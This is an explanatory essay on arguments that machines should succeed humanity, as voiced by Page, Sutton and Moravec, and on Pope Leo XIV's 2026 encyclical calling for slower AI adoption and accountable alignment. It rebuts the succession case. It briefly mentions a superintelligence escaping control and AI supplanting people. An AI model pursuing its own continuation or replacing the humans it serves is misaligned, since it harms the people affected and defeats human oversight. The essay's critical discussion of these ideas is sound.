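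Musk's account of Page's views has become harsher. In 2023 he said on television that Page wanted a "digital god" as soon as possible and did not take safety seriously enough (Fortune, 2023). Testifying in April 2026, he said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived (quoted in Aaj News, *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*). In Tegmark's account, Page says nothing like this and expects a good outcome.

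According to Roytburg, Musk told the court, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist.'" Musk was under oath, but he was recalling a conversation from about eleven years earlier, and the story helped his case. Tegmark was not neutral either, because Musk had given $10 million to the institute Tegmark co-founded. None of these accounts includes Page's version, but they agree closely enough to show that he made the accusation and thought machine minds could matter as much as human ones. The only evidence that Page would accept human extinction is Musk's word.

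### Thiel's hesitation

In June 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Peter Thiel, "I think you would prefer the human race to endure, right?" Thiel hesitated, said he didn't know, and said the question contained many others. When Douthat asked more directly whether the human race should survive, Thiel said "Yes", then added that he would also like people to "radically solve these problems". The Nation (2025) prints the exchange and reports that Thiel then talked about overcoming death.

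When Douthat asked Thiel whether he wanted the human race to endure, Thiel paused before saying yes. Quoting only the pause makes him sound as if he wanted humanity to end. According to Complex, Douthat had just described enthusiasts who hope AI will lead to a successor species or a merger of mind and machine. Thiel wants technology to make human bodies immortal, so he may have been wondering whether people changed that much would still count as the human race. He had not prepared for the question, so his pause is poor evidence of what he believes.

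| Speaker | Will machines replace people? | Could people prevent it? | Would it be good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Yes | Treats it as the natural course of cultural evolution | Yes, especially for people who move their minds into machines |
| Sutton | Yes, or augmented humans will | No | Yes, though some versions would be bad |
| Page, as others report | Yes, or people will merge with them | He worried that fear of AI would delay it | Almost certainly |
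| Musk | Increasingly likely | Expects people to lose control, but wants to shape AI's values | Not if people disappear |
| Thiel | No clear prediction | No clear view | Says the human race should survive, in transformed bodies |
| Kurzweil | No, people will merge with them | Thinks only a police state could stop the technology | Welcomes the merger |

### The case for succession

Sutton gives two reasons to welcome succession. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building one would be a triumph of that effort. He also asks listeners to take "the point of view of the universe", which he thinks has gone through great stages: stars, planets, life and now designed beings. He told Patel that living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas engineers can understand and improve what they design. In *The future of AI*, a February talk,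 Sutton (2026) urged people to embrace the step to designed beings with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". NUS News reports that he has called the outcome an "unalloyed good".

The universe has no preferences, so its "point of view" can only mean an impartial human judgement. Put together with the remarks of Page and Moravec, Sutton's appeal suggests this argument:

1. What matters is minds and their values, not the material they run on.
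2. Machine minds could have more of what matters than people do.
3. To favour humans anyway is therefore a prejudice, like racism.
4. So people should let machines take their place.

Even if the first three statements are true, the fourth does not follow. The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970 to criticise the way people treat animals, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous. They wanted equal suffering to count equally, whatever the species. That principle would forbid people to torture a conscious machine, but it would also forbid machines to kill or push aside eight billion people, whose interests would count just as much. Similarly, opponents of racism want every race to be treated equally, not one race to replace another.

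Replacing people would also gain very little, even if machines can spread through the galaxy more easily than bodies can, as Page may well be right to think. The galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so machines could leave the Solar System to humanity and still have more than 99.999999 per cent of them. The case for creating machine minds can be entirely correct without giving any reason to remove the people already here.

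The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a preference for humanity. He imagined wise, well-meaning aliens who conclude that the world would be better without people. He thought that humans who were persuaded to help them would have forgotten which side they were on. Supporters of succession can object that racists also appeal to loyalty. But a person can be loyal to her family without thinking other families inferior, and she does nothing wrong by refusing to give her home to a happier family.

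### Would the machines be conscious?

Page told Tegmark at dinner that asking whether machines would necessarily be conscious was a red herring. Consciousness is irrelevant to the prediction that machines will succeed humanity, since a machine with no feelings could still outcompete people. But it does matter to whether succession would be good, because machines that felt nothing could fill the galaxy with cities and telescopes that nobody would ever enjoy.

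Researchers disagree about what makes something conscious. Functionalists think it depends on what a system does with information, so a computer running the right program would be conscious. Supporters of integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, think it depends on how the physical parts act on one another. On their view, an ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness even if it simulated a human brain perfectly. Watching the machine could not settle this, because it would behave the same way under both theories. Asking it would not help much either, because a model trained on human writing has learned how people describe their feelings and could do the same whether or not it had any.

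Suppose a machine civilisation would contain a thousand times as much happiness as a human one if machines are conscious, and none if they are not. Even with only a 1 per cent chance that they are conscious, replacing people with machines would produce ten times as much happiness on average as keeping people. Anyone who chose by that average would accept a 99 per cent risk of a universe in which nobody feels anything, which many people would take as a reason to distrust the calculation. Even someone who trusts it should want to wait, because a century spent studying consciousness is only a ten-millionth of a billion-year future.

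### Would they carry human values?

Moravec's comparison with children suggests that machines would carry on what people care about. Patel objected that kinship does not guarantee this, since the Nazis were human too, and nobody would happily hand power to a generation of them. He suggested that people treat AI as good parents treat a child, teaching it to be honest and to refuse harmful requests but not planning its whole life.

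Sutton asked in reply whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. He thinks children will always develop values that seem strange to their grandparents, and that it is a kind of "entitlement" to insist that the future must suit the people who came first. This doubt undermines his optimism, because he has no basis for calling succession entirely good without a shared standard for judging values. If such a standard exists, people can reasonably demand that machines meet it before they take over.

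The comparison with children also fails because a child inherits a human body. Even if she rejects her parents' politics, she still feels pain, wants company and usually loves somebody. A machine would have only what came from its design and training. Today's language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they can at least describe what people value, but that does not mean they care about it. In his 2026 talk, Sutton predicted that future AI would learn from its own experience instead of human data. Such machines might be more capable, but they would inherit less of human culture, and Moravec called machines humanity's children because they would inherit that culture.

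Competition would not select for good values either. According to Metz and colleagues, Page expected the best intelligence to win. But a machine that used all its resources to grow would overtake one that used half of them for music or for looking after people, just as weeds often take over a garden because they spread quickly.

### Did anyone agree to it?

Sutton told Patel that it is very important for change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". If he means this strictly, he must reject most ways succession could happen. A company that built a superintelligence and lost control of it, for example, would have imposed the result on everyone. Sutton observes that most people have never had much influence over governments or atomic bombs, but their lack of influence doesn't mean they consented.

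People could end the human species voluntarily by having few children or by moving their minds into computers. In *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction*, Spinney (2026) retells an AI researcher's story about a Silicon Valley dinner where the guests all worked in AI. According to the researcher, the host told them they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically. He expected people to upload their minds instead.

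Humanity would die out slowly if it did so by choice. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and a population of eight billion would take about thirteen generations, or roughly 400 years, to fall below a million. Musk expects people to lose control within ten years, which would give hardly anyone the chance to choose.

### Replacing neurons one by one

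To show that a mind can survive a change of material, philosophers imagine replacing a brain gradually. A surgeon removes one neuron and puts in a chip that responds to every incoming signal exactly as the neuron did. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so the person talks and acts as before. The surgeon repeats this until none of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons is left.

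In Moravec's version, the patient is awake while a robot surgeon works down through the brain in thin layers. The robot scans a layer, writes a program that copies the layer's activity, and gives the patient a button that switches between the program and the living tissue. When the patient notices no difference, the robot connects the program permanently and removes the tissue. By the end, the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer, which the robot connects to a new body.

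Supporters argue that the person must survive the whole operation because no single neuron could make the difference between a conscious person and an empty machine. But the patient's experience might fade gradually, just as removing grains of sand one at a time eventually leaves no heap, even though no single removal seems to destroy it.

The philosopher David Chalmers replies that if experience faded, the patient would at some point see only a dull pink while sincerely insisting that he saw bright red. He would be thinking clearly and yet be completely wrong about his own experience, which Chalmers finds very hard to believe. The philosopher John Searle thought something like this could happen. A patient might feel his consciousness shrinking while his mouth went on saying that all was well. Pressing Moravec's button would not show which of them is right, because an accurate program would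 make the patient report no difference whether or not his experience had changed.

If Chalmers is right, the experiment shows that silicon can support a mind when it copies the organisation of a human brain, and that a person could survive such a replacement. It gives much less reason to think that a language model is conscious, because engineers did not build it by copying anyone's neurons.

The case of the operation gives no support to replacing everyone else, because the patient survives the gradual replacement of his body. He still has his memories, loves the same people and can finish the book he was reading. If a company builds a superintelligence and people then die out, nobody survives in a new body.

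### Human or extinct?

Kurzweil can call people human after they merge with machines because he imagines each person changing gradually, as the patient does, and because people will have created the machine part. Someone who defines humanity as a biological species would say that it had become extinct once the last living body was gone, even if nobody had died. Kurzweil and this person could agree on every fact and disagree only about the word "human". Pope Leo XIV's encyclical rejects replacement, and Catholics who believe that a person is a unity of body and soul would also dispute the facts, because they would doubt that the patient had survived.

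The disagreement is substantive if the machines do not continue anyone's life. Kurzweil's point that machines come from human civilisation would still be true, but it would not comfort the people they replaced. The question also matters for mind uploading. Tegmark said that uploading one's mind would amount to suicide if the upload felt nothing, according to Axios' *Life's third act* (2017).

Moravec's own forecast casts doubt on how long a patient would remain the same person, even if the operation succeeded. He expected uploaded people to copy themselves, merge their memories with other people's and replace their own skills with better ones. In the long run, he wrote, "you will remember mostly other people's experiences".

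## The Vatican on human limits and the pace of technology

The Catholic Church welcomes the removal of many human limits, disease above all, but teaches that being limited is part of being human, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil treat limits as defects that better engineering will remove. Vatican theologians were making the Church's argument about genes two decades before they applied it to AI. They turned to the pace of technology later, and Pope Leo XIV brought the two subjects together in his encyclical of May 2026.

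### Enhancement before AI

In *Communion and Stewardship* (2004), the International Theological Commission thought that even inheritable genetic changes would be acceptable in themselves if they cured disease, but it could not see how anyone would develop the method without losing many embryos. It rejected changes meant to improve healthy people, arguing that they assume people have a full right to dispose of their own biological nature and that they bind future people who had no say.

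The commission counted a possible gene therapy for Down's syndrome as healing, even though it would greatly change a person's appearance and mental abilities. Its test was therefore whether a change repairs a defect, however large the change.

*Dignitas Personae* (2008), an instruction from the Vatican's doctrinal office, has more authority because Pope Benedict XVI approved it. It added the argument that someone would need the power to decide which changes count as improvements, and would probably choose the qualities their own culture admires. People without those qualities would then suffer stigma. The office also saw in some proposals a dissatisfaction with human beings for being finite, which became the main theme of the later texts. Fukuyama and Sandel reached similar conclusions about equality without relying on theology.

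### From the Rome Call to *Antiqua et Nova*

The Vatican's first major initiative on AI was the Rome Call for AI Ethics. The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics institute, signed it in February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, the United Nations' food agency and an Italian minister. The signatories promised to respect six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. The call had little to do with human enhancement, and companies could follow all six principles without slowing down. There was no penalty for breaking them.

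On 14 June 2024, Pope Francis became the first pope to address a G7 summit. He told the leaders that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and urged them to ban lethal autonomous weapons. He also objected to programs that help judges predict whether a prisoner will offend again. He argued that people can change in ways that the past records used by these programs cannot predict.

Seven months later, the Vatican's dicasteries for doctrine and for culture wrote in *Antiqua et Nova* that AI can perform tasks but lacks "the ability to think". They noted that some people fear superintelligence could one day "eclipse the human person", while others would welcome this.

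The two dicasteries discussed extinction in their January 2025 passage on war. They wrote that some researchers see AI as an existential risk because it is a small step from weapons that kill precisely and autonomously to machines capable of destruction on a huge scale. They thought this danger deserved serious attention but considered misuse by malicious people more pressing. The Vatican thus acknowledged the risk of extinction mainly as a danger from weapons, whereas Hawking had feared a machine that was not intended as a weapon but competently pursued the wrong goal.

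### Slower adoption as care

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) argues that technology is growing faster than the laws, safeguards and public awareness that should govern it. In paragraph 106 he therefore asks for prudence, rigorous evaluation "and even, at times, a slower pace in adopting AI". He calls this responsible care for the human family and denies that it means opposing progress.

Suppose a city uses an AI system to decide who gets help with housing, and the system wrongly refuses 500 families a month. If the courts take a year to rule against it, 6,000 families will have been wrongly refused. If the city had started by using the system for a tenth of its cases, the number would be 600. Slower adoption limits the harm done before the courts rule, even if they work no faster.

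Decisions of this kind worry Leo most. He writes that when an algorithm selects who deserves help and nobody answers for the result, the exclusion of vulnerable people looks neutral and becomes hard to contest. He also argues that AI is not morally neutral, because its designers decide what it measures and what it ignores. For example, the housing system might count missed rent payments but not the illness that caused them. Leo wants someone to be responsible at every stage, from design to use, and wants people to be able to challenge decisions and obtain a remedy.

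He contrasts two building projects from the Bible. The builders of the Tower of Babel followed a single plan that ended up dehumanising them. Under Nehemiah, the people of Jerusalem shared the responsibility for rebuilding their city piece by piece. Nehemiah's method is slower, but a mistake in one stretch of wall doesn't bring down the rest.

### Why alignment is not enough

In paragraph 107, Leo asks who decides what an aligned model should value. Making AI more moral, he writes, "is not enough if that morality is determined by a few". He wants the public to be able to discuss the ethical frameworks that companies build into their models, and to judge them by shared standards of social justice. Otherwise, he fears, the companies' moral views will become an "invisible infrastructure".

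This problem would remain even if researchers solved the one that troubled Hawking. Two companies could each build a perfectly obedient model but train them to express different views on assisted dying. Millions of people would then hear one view or the other, depending on which product they used. Anthropic publishes the principles it trains Claude to follow, so people can read and criticise them. This meets part of Leo's demand, but the company still makes the final decision.

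The Church publishes its moral teaching, gives reasons for it, and cannot stop anyone from ignoring it, though a critic could reply that a small group of men in Rome still decides moral questions for more than a billion Catholics. By contrast, a person denied a loan because of a model's assessment may never find out which values shaped that assessment.

Leo does not say that alignment is unnecessary. If a superintelligence escaped control, the public would have no chance to debate its values, so people who fear that outcome can reasonably want alignment first. He calls for more active politics, "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating", so that communities could ask questions before the technology was in place. Zuckerberg also fears that a few people will control AI, but his answer is to give everyone access quickly.

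### Disarming AI

The encyclical's most quoted word on pace is "disarm". When Leo presented the text on 25 May, he said he had spoken to people in the industry, including "very troubling voices" who warned of autonomous weapons beyond effective human control, according to OSV News' *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed* (2026). These conversations convinced him that AI "needs to be disarmed".

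In paragraph 110, Leo describes an "armed" mentality that extends beyond weapons and drives companies and governments to race for more powerful algorithms and larger datasets. He says disarming AI means freeing it from that mentality and from monopolies, and rejecting the assumption that technical power gives anyone the right to govern. He adds that this does not mean rejecting technology. Commonweal connects the passage with his appeals elsewhere in the encyclical to disarm armies and to stop using words as weapons.

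In paragraph 110, Leo questions why anyone wants to win the AI race. If winning alone brought less power and prestige, a company would do better to slow down whenever its rival did. But his appeal works only if each side believes the other has accepted it too. Countries that disarm usually do so together and let inspectors count the remaining weapons. Paragraph 110 does not mention inspectors, and a government that distrusts its rival will still want them.

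### How this differs from a moratorium

Unlike the 2023 pause letter, which specified an activity to pause, a threshold and a minimum period, Leo's three paragraphs set no threshold, date or condition for starting again. Paragraph 106 concerns adoption, so a hospital could follow it by waiting for good evidence while laboratories went on training larger models. Paragraphs 107 and 110 are broader, covering politics and the AI race, but neither includes a call for any laboratory to stop.

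Journalists have sometimes made the teaching sound more like a halt than it is. ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026) reported that the encyclical called for "a slowdown" of the technology. After Dario Amodei's September essay, Wysocki (2026) wrote in the Jesuit magazine *America* that Leo had been talking about a pause long before (*What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'*). "Slowdown" is a fair summary of paragraph 107, but "pause" is too strong for any of the three paragraphs if it means that companies stop training.

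Leo had a reason to avoid technical detail, since he warns in paragraph 98 that any statement about AI may soon be out of date. A threshold based on GPT-4 would have looked odd in 2026. But without such detail, nobody can tell whether a government has complied, so a minister could delay one school chatbot, approve everything else, and claim to be following the Pope.

### Olah at the launch

According to the National Catholic Reporter (2026), Leo was the first pope to present his own encyclical in person, and he shared the platform with Christopher Olah, a 33-year-old atheist who co-founded Anthropic. Olah leads research into what happens inside AI models.

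In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, Olah (2026) said that every leading AI laboratory, including his own, works under incentives "that can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". He listed the need to make money and stay at the forefront of research, geopolitical pressure, and ordinary pride and ambition. He said good intentions do not remove these influences, so the world needs informed critics whom these incentives cannot sway. The Next Web judged in *From the Vatican stage, Anthropic's Chris Olah says AI cannot be steered* that no leader of a major AI company had made this case on such a prominent platform before.

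Olah's admission supports Leo's demand for independent oversight, and it carries some weight because he was describing his own company's weakness. But it did Anthropic little harm. The company benefits from a reputation for honesty, and it can welcome critics without giving them any power to stop it. In the Vatican's text of *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (Leo XIV, 2026), Leo thanked Olah and accepted his invitation "to walk together, to listen and to speak".

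Other technologists have been less welcoming. In November 2025 Leo wrote to a conference of AI builders in Rome that "every design choice expresses a vision of humanity", the Catholic News Agency (2025) reported. He later put almost the same sentence into the encyclical. When he posted similar words on X, Marc Andreessen replied with a mocking meme, which he later deleted. The meme contained no argument, but Andreessen had already argued in his manifesto that slowing AI leads to deaths.

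### Warnings without panic

By September 2026 several AI companies had called for a slowdown, and President Trump had called the danger a hoax. On 28 September, on a flight home from France, a journalist asked Pope Leo what the United States and China should do about catastrophic risks. According to ABC News, he replied that people should take the experts' concerns seriously and that he did not think they were "fake news". He also said he was not in panic mode and slept at night.

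Mares (2026) gives the fullest account in *Pope Leo XIV says he's not losing sleep over AI apocalypse fears*. Leo mentioned a report that the head of Nvidia had found a way to put guardrails into AI, and remarked that the same man wanted no limits and no government regulation. He said the Vatican's own AI commission was promoting dialogue and study so that AI "does not get to a point where it could destroy humanity". The commission was first meant to coordinate the use of AI inside Vatican City, according to OSV News' *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real, but panic is not the* (2026). Leo added that he was "relatively optimistic".

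These were unprepared answers on an aeroplane, so they have far less authority than the encyclical. They still show a change of emphasis since *Antiqua et Nova*, because Leo spoke of AI itself reaching a point where it could destroy humanity, without tying the danger to weapons. He did not estimate how likely this was. He relied on specialists, as someone without technical training has to, but they disagree with one another.

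A month later, on 30 October, Leo was more specific about what he wanted when he addressed a meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life with the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who wrote with Hawking in 2014, took part. Leo said that people already know many of the right ethical principles but lack institutions to put them into practice. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) quotes his request for "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability". This is close to Amodei's plan for outside evaluators and Gates's idea of an international agency. Leo did not say who would run the institutions or what they could do to a company or country that refused to cooperate.

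### Four responses to being finite

In *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, published in March 2026, the International Theological Commission describes four ways people can respond to knowing that they will die. They can treat their finite life as all there is, flee into a false infinity, or try to come to terms with their limits. They can also live with the tension between being finite and longing for more, hoping to receive fulfilment as a gift.

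The commission recommends the last of these, and regards both transhumanism and posthumanism as failed attempts to remove the tension. A transhumanist might want to live for a thousand years with her memories and character intact. A posthumanist, as the commission uses the word, would not mind if no distinct person existed at the end, because she doesn't think any part of the human form has to survive. Kurzweil's hopes are mostly transhumanist. Moravec's uploaded people, who would remember mostly other people's experiences, are closer to the posthumanist idea.

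In the first paragraph of its document, the commission warns against both denying human weakness and resigning ourselves "to all the limitations and fragilities of life". It objects to the dream of an evolutionary leap in which people invent themselves. It also argues that such dreams focus on the individual while the market decides who benefits, so people with few opportunities may end up with less freedom than before.

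### Leo's argument from limits

Leo develops the case in paragraphs 115 to 128 of the encyclical. He argues that care and love grow where people meet one another's limits, and that a culture that sees people as perfectible comes to regard some lives as less worthy. He accepts that people long to be more than they are, but he believes the true "more than human" comes by grace, the help God gives freely, so nobody can manufacture it.

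Readers can accept much of this without being Catholic. The National Catholic Register's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’* argues that Leo deliberately starts from a natural humanism because people who have lost their sense of human greatness could not understand why God would become human. The table separates the premises.

| Premise | Does it need faith? |
|---|---|
| Every person is limited, depends on others and will die | No |
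| Care and love grow largely through meeting other people's limits | No; experience can support it or count against it |
| If a society treats people as perfectible, it will value unimproved lives less | No; this is a prediction about societies |
| All people have equal dignity, whatever their abilities | No, though the Church bases it on creation by God |
| People long for something beyond their limits | No |
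| Only God's grace can satisfy that longing | Yes |

The premise about care fits ordinary experience. Parents grow attached to a baby partly by looking after her while she is helpless, and friendships often deepen when one friend is ill. But this does not mean that removing a limit reduces love. The historian Lawrence Stone argued in 1977 that English parents once held back their affection because so many children died. Other historians have since found diaries full of grief that contradict Stone. In either account, parents did not begin to love their children less when fewer of them died.

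The prediction about unimproved lives is harder to judge. Denmark has offered all pregnant women screening for Down's syndrome since 2004, and more than nine in ten of those who receive the diagnosis end the pregnancy. Leo's supporters can cite this as an example of a society choosing against people who fall short of an ideal. Yet in the United States, which also has widespread screening, life expectancy for people with the condition rose from about 25 years in the early 1980s to about 60, because doctors stopped withholding heart surgery and families stopped sending children to institutions. Selection before birth has therefore coincided with better treatment of people born with the condition. The prediction may still come true for enhancement, especially if employers and schools begin to expect it.

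Without the last premise, the argument gives people reasons to be careful about enhancement but does not show that every enhancement is wrong. A safe drug that slightly improved memory, for example, might not harm anyone's dignity. The last premise lets Leo make the much stronger claim that a person who looks to technology for ultimate fulfilment is looking in the wrong place. Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years illustrates the point, since someone who lives that long is still finite. A transhumanist can answer that she never asked for infinity and would be happy with 1,400 years.

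### Medicine also removes limits

The idea that love grows within limits raises a fair question about why anyone should cure a disease. Bostrom attacked this way of thinking in *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005), long before Leo's encyclical. In the story, a dragon that stands for ageing and death eats thousands of people every day. People come to believe it belongs to the natural order because nobody can stop it, and the king's adviser on morality says that a finite life is a blessing. When engineers finally kill the dragon, everyone realises how many people they could have saved by starting earlier.

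The fable is a strong reply to anyone who says that death is good because it is natural, but that is not Leo's position. The Church runs thousands of hospitals and has never taught that people should leave illness untreated to encourage compassion. A nurse can believe that caring for a dying man brings out the best in people and still want him to recover.

Ageing is a difficult case for both the commission's test of repairing a defect and Leo's argument, because neither sets an age at which healing stops. A drug that delayed ageing would both prevent disease and lengthen life. The Church has not objected to the rise in average life expectancy at birth from about 32 years in 1900 to about 73 now.

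Leo objects to people who cannot accept any limit and therefore see weakness, their own or someone else's, as a failure. He can say that the number of years is not his concern. A Catholic could take the drug gratefully and still accept that she will die. This makes his argument more defensible but less useful to legislators, because a law cannot ban an attitude. *Dignitas Personae* is more useful to them when it asks who will decide which human qualities count as improvements.

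Some transhumanists are Christians who see no need to choose between technology and grace. The Christian Transhumanist Association, founded in the United States in 2014, teaches that God calls people to take part in renewing creation, including by working against illness and death. Its members can cite the Vatican in support, since *Antiqua et Nova* describes science and technology as part of people's collaboration with God "in perfecting the visible creation". They disagree with the Vatican about how far that collaboration extends, because Leo holds that people can improve the conditions of human life but that only God can raise them above it.

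### Does AI understand what it produces?

In paragraph 99, Leo writes that AI systems have no body, "do not feel joy or pain" and "do not understand what they produce". He calls their learning a form of statistical adaptation that is effective but involves no inner growth. Many researchers would dispute at least part of this, and the word "understand" covers several different abilities.

In one ordinary sense, someone understands arithmetic if she can use it correctly on problems she has not seen before. AI systems do very well by this standard. Geoffrey Hinton argues that a model cannot reliably predict the next word of a difficult text without understanding the text. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), by Kenneth Li and colleagues, offers small-scale evidence. They trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal record of the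 board. When they altered that record, the model changed its moves to suit the new position.

John Searle's best-known thought experiment supports Leo's view. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following a rule book. His answers are perfect, but he does not understand them. Searle concluded that following rules never amounts to understanding. Critics reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese even if he does not.

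Leo's reason is that AI lacks "the affective, relational and spiritual perspective" through which people grow in wisdom. On this definition, understanding grief requires having lost someone, so a machine can write an excellent condolence letter without understanding grief. That is a reasonable use of "understand", but a doctor who has never been seriously ill can still understand cancer well enough to treat it, so AI's lack of experience does not settle what it can do.

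The claim about feelings is even less certain. In the paragraph before it, Leo writes that the internal representations and processes of these systems remain unknown. If that is right, nobody can have looked inside them and found no joy or pain. His denial must come from his view of a person as a unity of body and soul, and readers who do not share that view have less reason to accept the denial.

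At the launch, Olah said his research team had found evidence of introspection and "internal states that functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". The word "functionally" matters because a state can affect a model's behaviour as fear affects a person's without the model feeling anything. Olah said he did not know what the findings meant and asked for continued discernment. His company might gain from making its models seem mysterious, but he claimed much less about the findings than he might have been tempted to.

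Leo has since drawn a legal conclusion from his view. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* reports that on 30 October he told the scientists that "machines are tools, not persons". He warned that giving AI systems legal personhood could hide human responsibility and leave injured people facing "a faceless entity". This argument would be sound even if machines had feelings. A company that could blame its model for an accident would have less reason to prevent the next one, and a legislature could protect machines from cruelty, as it protects animals, without making them legally responsible.

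Leo's case for a slower pace does not depend on paragraph 99 either. A housing system that wrongly refuses families harms them whether or not it understands the refusal letters. If he is wrong and AI understands a great deal, it is also more capable, which gives people more reason to be careful with it.

### Would a slower pace hurt the poor?

If Gates is right about what AI can do for the poorest countries, delay could hurt them most. A rich patient who has to wait for an AI diagnosis can see a doctor instead, but a poor one may have no doctor to see. This is a serious objection for a Church that claims a special duty to the poor.

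Whether delay helps or harms depends on how likely the technology is to fail. Suppose a diagnostic system would save 1,000 lives a year in a country with few doctors if it works, so delaying it for a six-month trial would mean 500 preventable deaths. But the system may have been trained on patients elsewhere and be badly wrong about local diseases, in which case it would cause 4,000 deaths before anyone stopped it. If the chance of such a failure is one in five, skipping the trial causes 400 more deaths on average than it prevents. If the chance is one in twenty, skipping it prevents 275 more deaths than it causes. At one in nine, both choices lead to the same number of deaths on average. Leo's words "at times" allow for both results, and an official who applied paragraph 106 to every clinic without considering the chance of failure could cause many deaths.

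Leo also wants poor people to have more access to AI. In paragraph 109 he takes the old Catholic principle that the goods of the earth are meant for everyone and applies it to AI and to the education people need to use it. He asks who can train these models and who is "merely subjected to them". He also draws attention to the badly paid, often hidden workers on whom AI systems depend.

He returned to inequality in August 2026, when he told an international group of Catholic legislators that AI was one of "the defining questions of our age" (Leo XIV, 2026, *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*). He warned that AI could become a tool of "economic colonialism" (Gioino, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*). On this view, poor countries can lose from fast adoption as well as from delay. For example, a health ministry that comes to rely on a foreign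 company's model may have to accept whatever price the company later sets, and may lose control of its patients' data.

Olah raised the same problem from inside the industry. He said AI may replace human labour on a very large scale while a handful of wealthy countries own most of the technology. Those countries could use taxes to support their own displaced workers, but Olah pointed out that no mechanism exists for sharing the gains with the rest of the world. A slower pace would give governments more time to create one, though they might waste that time.

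The Church's principle of subsidiarity, which holds that the smallest body able to make a decision should make it, partly answers the question of who should wait. Leo wants communities to make choices and corrections themselves instead of inspecting standards that others have already set. A district with one doctor for 50,000 people could then accept an imperfect diagnostic system at once, while a city full of hospitals waited for the trial. This works for diagnosis because each community bears most of the risk of its own choice, but not for training a superintelligence, because a single laboratory's mistake could affect every district on Earth.
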